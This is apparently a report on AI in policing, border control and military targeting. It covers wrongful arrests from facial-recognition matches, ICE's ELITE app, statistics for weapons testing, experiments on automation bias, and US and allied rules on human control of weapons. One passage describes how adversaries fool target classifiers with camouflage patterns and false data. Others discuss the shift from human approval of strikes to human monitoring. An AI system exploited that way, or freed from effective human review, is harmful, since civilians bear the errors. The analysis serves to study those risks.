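The American Civil Liberties Union knows of 15 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran.

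In 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car from a stranger in a parking lot. Software compared security footage of the seller with a gallery of images and flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores like this one cannot be read as probabilities.

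The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up shown to the buyer and his brother. A line-up is poor confirmation of a face match because, like a copied database entry, it largely repeats the first piece of evidence. When the software picks an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick him too.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after AI facial recognition misidentified her. A detective had checked the match by comparing her licence and social media pictures with the suspect, and judged that the face, build and hair agreed. Her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away, Thubron reports in *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*. Christopher Gatlin was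 held for 17 months after police arrested him over a match to a grainy picture of a hooded man, though Lipps's lawyer believes hers is the longest wrongful detention of its kind.

Facial recognition can match a photograph correctly and still lead police to the wrong person, an error that a more accurate algorithm would not prevent. In another Jacksonville case, a man posing as someone else sent photographs he had taken from the internet to an undercover officer who was pretending to be a 13-year-old girl. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, a supermarket manager. Police, prosecutors and a judge all missed that he was not the sender, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026).

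Since May 2025, ICE and CBP officers have also been able to use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid, although ICE has called its results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

### Scoring travellers, cargo and visa applicants

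Risk scoring starts before anyone reaches the border. Airlines and shippers send passenger and cargo details ahead, and CBP's Automated Targeting System compares them with watchlists and with rules that describe suspicious patterns. Officers then question some of the passengers and examine some of the containers. For example, a rule might flag a new importer whose declared cargo is too light for its container, giving officers a reason to search the container for evidence.

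A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train entering by land by 2027, usually with X-rays or gamma rays, according to GAO. If everything were scanned, officers would have to choose which of many more images to study and which lorries to open, rather than which lorries to scan.

Three American agencies screen visa applicants for crime, terrorism and other concerns. Their findings support recommendations, and an official then decides. ICE plans to move its part of this work to Palantir's Foundry platform but has not disclosed whether the move will add AI, according to Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*. An ICE model, the "Hurricane Score", estimates how likely a person released from immigration detention under supervision is to miss required check-ins. Officers may consider the score when making decisions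 about that person.

People can be flagged at the border for something other than a crime. An ICE agent in Maine judged Carlyn Williams, who had been observing immigration arrests, to be a potential threat and entered her name and vehicle into a Palantir case-management system. The government has acknowledged that this entry led border officers to stop her in March 2026 as she returned from Canada, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The stop required no software error, since the system passed the agent's judgement to officers who had never met her.

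Few results have been published, and the best come from Europe. EU countries screen air passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice noted in 2022 that at least five of every six people flagged by the automatic checks in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on human review, to be false positives. The share of hits was still much higher than in the million-traveller example, perhaps because officials count a possible database match as a hit even if the passenger has committed no crime. The court allowed the screening to continue but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, because neither reviewers nor passengers could find out why such a system had flagged someone.

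In 2020 Britain dropped a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green for risk, after campaigners went to court over its use of nationality. They argued that more refusals for a nationality raised its risk rating, which led to closer scrutiny and still more refusals.

### A map of people to arrest

ICE's ELITE app, made by Palantir, shows possible deportation targets on a map. It opens a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address, according to 404 Media's *ELITE*. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports that the data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The app also uses data from other agencies and private data brokers.

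Officers can use the map to find one person or an area where many targets seem to live, and the two uses lead to different errors. In an invented example, an address is right 80 percent of the time and the immigration record behind it is up to date 90 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, officers who knock on a door have a 72 percent chance of finding a person they may deport. Now suppose the map shows 100 targets in a neighbourhood of 2,000 people. That may be an unusually high density, but 19 of every 20 residents whom officers meet in the street are not targets.

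A lawsuit in Oregon showed how ICE agents went to an area, checked vehicles, matched faces and quickly decided whom to detain, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. One officer testified that ELITE gave probabilities, not certainty. Other testimony described verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The judge doubted that the leads were reliable and broadly halted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon, as Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit* reports.

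DHS describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description keeps it out of the "high-impact" category, which carries stricter safeguards. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids* that the description conflicts with the sworn testimony. They find no public information on how accurate the app is or how people review its output. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE and gave new employees access before they had passed background checks.

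### What happened to the staff?

Most of the evidence suggests that staff are redeployed. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, police fixed facial recognition cameras to lampposts and watched them remotely, so no van or crew had to stand by. Officers still waited in the street to make stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. They made more than 170 arrests, about one every 35 minutes of operation. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, but this fall cannot be attributed to the cameras without comparison to a similar area that had none.

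CBP added equipment on the Canadian border but could not staff the work it created. The number of specialists who monitor the sensors has been below target for five years, and the gap has widened since 2023. FedScoop reports that CBP officials blame low pay, long background checks and few chances of promotion. According to Jacobs's *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, ICE bought software that ranks leads and speeds up warrant paperwork that used to take investigators days. ICE was recruiting at the same time, so the software probably gave a growing workforce more people to pursue.

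### Armed police robots

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone. Commanders decided to use the robot and an operator steered it, so AI did not choose the target or the moment.

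San Francisco's elected supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. Supporters wanted police to have the option in another case like the one in Dallas. Opponents feared that police would use force more readily if they faced no danger themselves. The counterargument is that an officer who is not in danger can wait before using force. Both effects are plausible, and one killing is too little evidence to tell which is stronger.

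Police have since used robots mainly to observe scenes and communicate with people. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a four-legged robot into a house where a man had barricaded himself. He shot the robot, and officers later arrested him. Several manufacturers, including the robot's maker, had pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose machines, but the pledge does not bind police forces or other companies.

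### What American and European law allow

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. The main limit is the Constitution's requirement of probable cause for an arrest, which courts are only now applying to software. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a false match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case is not yet decided, and the ruling does not settle how much corroboration is enough. A line-up like the one in Jacksonville might be enough.

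Cities and states add their own rules. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 over a false face recognition match and stopped making arrests based on a match alone. North Dakota bars lethal weapons on police drones but has allowed less lethal weapons since 2015.

Federal agencies must also follow White House rules for high-impact AI, which set an April 2026 deadline for minimum safeguards, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The rules exempt national security systems and largely exempt small pilot projects. Whether the rules apply also depends on how an agency classifies its own tools. Just Security found that, in an earlier inventory, DHS often seems to have treated a tool as harmless to rights whenever a person reviewed its output. In 2026, the department deleted all the safeguard entries, previously marked "in-progress", for one high-impact tool in its inventory,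 FedScoop reports.

The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use, and the country must have passed a law allowing it. The act also bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. London's cameras fall outside the act because Britain has left the EU, and a British court has upheld their use.

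The act's exceptions are widest at borders. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its ban on live face recognition does not cover border-control areas. The act classes most AI for border and migration checks as "high-risk", so suppliers must test and document it and people must oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Normally two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this rule for police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate.

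## How often do these systems err, and do human checks catch the errors?

The European rule that two people must confirm a face match depends on people noticing when the software is wrong. The same is true when armed forces have a person approve each strike. Armies publish few error rates, so outsiders mostly cannot tell how often the software errs. In some experiments on human checks, people gave up correct judgements when a machine disagreed, while in others they ignored the machine. The difference probably depends largely on whether people have their own evidence to compare with the machine's answer.

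### Why test results mislead

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test. Suppose a classifier labels 95 percent of objects correctly in clear weather and 60 percent in smoke or rain. If nine in ten test images are clear, it scores 91.5 percent. At a front where only four in ten images are clear, the same software is right 74 percent of the time. Engineers call this change in conditions distribution shift. They can predict its effect if they have tested the software in each condition and know how common each one will be, but they cannot predict the effect of objects that nobody thought to include in the test, such as a new type of vehicle for which the software has no label.

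Enemies also look for failures deliberately. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 1,000 hides a tank from the classifier. Testers who try 100 random patterns have about a 10 percent chance of finding one that works. But an enemy who finds such a pattern can paint it on every tank, and the software will miss nearly all of them. The search is much easier with a captured copy of the software, and Russia left the computers in some of its attack drones unencrypted. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that false data fed in by an enemy can also distort the output of military AI in unpredictable ways.

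Developers respond to new disguises by retraining the software, so the version in use soon differs from the one that passed the test. Retraining can change any of a network's weights, so a version that recognises the latest decoy may be worse at recognising an ordinary lorry. Engineers can test the new version on stored images within hours, but those images show earlier battlefield conditions.

### How many trials does it take to rule out a rare failure?

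If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, this is about 5 percent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record is 3 ÷ *n*. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

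| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure every ten days for software that judges 1,000 objects a day.

Flight tests rarely come close to these numbers. The X-62A jet passed all 14 points in the test of its safety limits. Even if these had been 14 independent trials of the same thing, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 19 percent. The engineers also had a mathematical argument that their method keeps the aircraft within its limits as long as their model of the aircraft is accurate. No comparable proof exists for a system that recognises tanks, because nobody can define exactly what counts as a picture of a tank.

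Trials are often not independent either. Suppose a drone makes 30 flights and passes over the same parked tank ten times on each. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials this is worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of passes per flight and *r* is how strongly results within a flight resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 passes are worth only about 55 independent trials. A perfect record would then rule out failure rates above about 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

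Simulators can supply many more trials, but only of problems that their programmers thought to include. Updates increase the number of trials needed. If developers release a new version every week and want to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 each time, they need almost 4,300 trials a day.

### Who tests American weapons?

American weapons go through developmental testing, in which engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, and operational testing, in which troops use it in realistic conditions. Operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. For AI, these tests can also include jamming, tired operators and an opposing team that tries to deceive the software.

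In 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun, Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee these tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly.

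The Pentagon's testing-oversight office was to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). A letter from critics in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives slightly different figures, taken from the GAO. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and weapon programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost six. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

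GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. The audit is good evidence that oversight has weakened. It would take years of field data to show whether the weapons have become worse.

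New kinds of weapon may also bypass the office's oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for prototypes, and the auditors were concerned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn about defects.

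Testing rules have changed more slowly than staffing. In December 2025 the GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the start, test repeatedly during development and keep collecting users' feedback. The Pentagon's rules for buying software already included some of these practices, which suit software that changes often, but its rules for most major weapons largely omitted them. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The critics in Congress wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

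### Do people follow the machine or ignore it?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then saw an answer, right or wrong at random, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their own.

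Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But switching was sometimes the right choice, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who relies on it too much.

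Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. If only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

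The same experiment is doubtful evidence that aversion is far more common than automation bias, even though both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably includes many cases where people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, because the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice.

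*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that Israeli researchers and an American colleague ran with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

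These results are strong evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because someone can reject more proposals without rejecting the mistaken ones. Participants in a study may also take more care than the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target from Lavender.

### When the evidence disappears from the screen

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest sign of overtrust, from a simulation of drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

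When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right in only 54 percent. Participants who changed their answers had initially been less confident (49 out of 100) than those who kept their answers (66).

An Australian experiment found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels in the style of recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. With only 81 participants,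 the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Participants in both experiments knew that the AI could be wrong, so a warning alone does not explain the difference. Military training may have helped the Australian trainees, and the robot's human manner may have made it more persuasive. Most likely, the results differed because the trainees could see the rifle or camera, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. An officer who approves an entry on a list without seeing the intelligence behind it is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

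This comparison is tentative because the tasks differed in many ways. There is also little evidence on more senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges about what makes them trust AI, but trust is a poor guide to how many mistakes they would catch.

### A day's review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 100 are wrong. Ten reviewers each check 100 proposals in an eight-hour shift, which gives them just under five minutes per proposal. If they catch half of the errors and reject nothing else, they approve 950 targets a day, of which 50 are wrong, or 1,500 wrong targets in a 30-day month.

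Having a second person review every proposal may not help if the number of staff stays the same. Each reviewer would then have 200 proposals and less than two and a half minutes for each. If each reviewer still caught half of the wrong targets, and the two reviewers' errors were independent, 25 wrong targets would remain. But if haste cut the catch rate to 30 percent, 49 would remain, almost as many as the 50 left after one careful review.

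Better software can make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review of experiments by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose the software in the example improves until only ten proposals a day are wrong, and the reviewers, who now each see one error a day, catch only 20 percent of them. Eight errors get through instead of 50, so the better software is still much safer, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors.

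### What makes a check real

To catch errors, a reviewer needs time, information from outside the software, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Reviewers tend to have less time as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks, staff are working through their prepared list and commanders start demanding new targets. The newest targets, which have had the least scrutiny, may therefore get the fastest review.

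Reviewers need a recent image, a public map or a report from another source to catch a mistake that every screen repeats, such as the outdated label on the school in Minab. They also have to know which records come from the same original source. More time alone does not help much. The legal article *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues for verification at every stage, including measures that do not depend on the operator. For example, staff could remove outdated entries before the software uses them.

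Reviewers also cannot correct errors they never see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which AI highlights a single building while aircraft run low on fuel. A commander can reject that building but may not learn that the software discarded a better option. To catch such errors, reviewers would need to sample the discarded options as well as the proposals.

People can have formal authority to refuse while their incentives favour approval. American immigration officers who had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day had a reason not to question a lead. A commander who asks officers to justify refusals but not approvals creates a similar pressure. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce it.

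Commanders can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the proposals, with safeguards so that none can lead to a strike. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If each of ten reviewers received two planted errors a day, the unit would have 100 results in five days, enough to estimate the share caught to within about 10 percentage points. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

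### Do explanations, confidence displays and training help?

Explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the software's advice, and more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers. The researchers also report more thoughtful evaluation. Greater acceptance is useful if the advice is good, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong target could do harm. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite research that favours designs that prompt users to verify an answer independently.

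A confidence display helps only if the confidence is accurate. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians hardly reacted to the description. The cadets' response would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false claim of thorough testing could therefore mislead trained officers more than civilians.

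Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not assign training at random, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier, before AI tools became common. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introductory course could backfire by making wary people overconfident. A better test would train half of a group of officers, then count how many wrong targets each half approved and how many right ones it rejected.

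### Would people do better alone?

Supporters of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. Before the robot gave any advice, Holbrook's participants got 28 percent of their answers wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner, and write that its Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The Pentagon's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis correctly showed the plane climbing.

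People also make mistakes, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from software. But this does not show that adding software, or a person to check it, reduces errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, people working alone are wrong on 160, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 228 cases, and the software will be right in 144 of them. Reviewers who settle these disagreements will make fewer errors than the software alone only if they choose correctly more than 63 percent of the time. If they always trust their own judgment, errors rise from 100 to 160.

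A fair comparison would give the same cases to people alone, software alone and people using software, with the same time limits and a realistic mix of military and civilian objects. It would count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets, because they cause different harms, and report errors per day as well as per decision. It would also need conditions that resemble combat. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that people under the stresses of combat may make very different decisions from the same information.

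The researchers would also have to know the right answers. That is easy with pictures of aircraft, but after a real strike, investigators may have to visit the site to establish who was in the building.

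## What human control do governments and suppliers require?

American policy requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before troops receive them, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It leaves the amount of human judgement to be decided case by case. Other governments use similarly flexible wording. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit in its contract with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

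### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before the weapon fires, by choosing where to send it, for how long and against what. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

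An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check the test plans or results, the legal review, and whether operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Developers who retrain their software every few weeks therefore have to judge when small changes add up to a substantial one.

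Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only their use against equipment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is exempt, but a sentry gun that selected people as targets would need approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

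Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the current version came out in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Horowitz also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier. The Navy can therefore keep the guns that protect its ships, but how strict the policy is depends on the officials who apply it. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border agencies.

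### From approval to monitoring

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. The strategy also called for new AI contracts to allow any lawful use, a term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic in September 2025.

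In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in a story carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

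The change from approval to monitoring matters most when staff are overloaded. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes a day, 100 of them mistaken, and officers have time to examine 600. If each strike needs approval, the other 400 do not happen, and the army loses some opportunities. If strikes go ahead unless somebody objects, all 400 happen, including about 40 mistaken ones.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice, because the relevant chapter concerns the future. The statement does not define "critical", and if it describes policy, it is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that select their own targets. The doctrine also warns against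 relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor an AI system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon supervised by a person could meet that definition without that person approving its targets.

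Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the short deadline and wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December no new version appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing the changes, so the 2023 text is the best available guide but may no longer be complete.

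### One drone under seven policies

Britain's 2022 policy promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the British campaign group Drone Wars, calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Ministers are now reconsidering that promise. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The Greek news site in.gr reports that he maintained this did not contradict existing policy. That is plausible, because a policy that lets human involvement vary with the context may allow very little in some contexts.

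The new British government has since "doubled down" on military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Overton (2026) writes in *Autonomous military targeting* that the defence ministry does not record civilian harm properly. Without such records, Britain would struggle to tell whether less human involvement was causing more civilian deaths.

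The national formulas differ widely, even when applied to a single weapon. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise and attack preset classes of military target, according to in.gr. Suppose a commander sends a similar drone to search a five-kilometre square for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. An operator can call it back until jamming cuts the link. The software does not keep learning in flight.

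| Government or alliance | Wording or position | Could its forces use the drone this way? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, after two senior reviews or a waiver |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Perhaps, if choosing the area, time and type of target is enough |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Probably, because the commander remains responsible |
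| China | Would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, defined narrowly | Yes, because the drone falls outside the definition |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Yes, if Russia considers the control sufficient |
| Israel | Human judgement throughout a weapon's life, including design and testing | Probably, because people designed, tested and launched it |
| Ukraine | Officers say that a person makes the final decision | No, if that is a rule for every attack |

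In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, Chinese diplomats proposed to prohibit weapons with five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and expand their own abilities by learning. If a weapon must have all five, the drone is clearly outside the ban, and so is almost any weapon a commander would want. Russian diplomats have used a definition of autonomous weapons that leaves out munitions, so it might not cover a drone that explodes on its target, even if the drone chose the target itself.

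Ukraine's position is harder to establish, because its officers' statements are not a published rule. Mykola Zinkevych, whose robot guarded the crossroads, insists that a human must decide, while a former defence minister has described tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Both accounts may be accurate if practice differs between units, or if the rule for targeting equipment is looser than the rule for targeting people.

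The Pentagon's own statements also conflict. Its directive allows the drone after review, but a promise that a human is always in the loop, taken literally, would rule it out. In wartime, governments face pressure to adopt the looser reading. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their limits, and that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose targets when jamming prevents human control.

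### Are the American rules kept?

In October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

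The auditors looked at ten of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building with AI. Even if they had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring.

The findings on staffing are firmer because they cover the whole oversight office rather than a sample. Military Times reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or about 100 projects per person. By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its own plan. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organised it were busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a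 charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

The audit does not show that the Pentagon has broken Directive 3000.09. The directive is binding within the department, whereas the principles come from a memo that the GAO's Alissa Czyz described as less than a formal instruction. Reviews of individual weapons under the directive are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot count how many weapons passed, failed or received a waiver. The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether the autonomous weapons that office oversees have met the standards. Hegseth has cut most of the office's staff, which is indirect evidence of weakness.

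### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also restrict how the armed forces use its product. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

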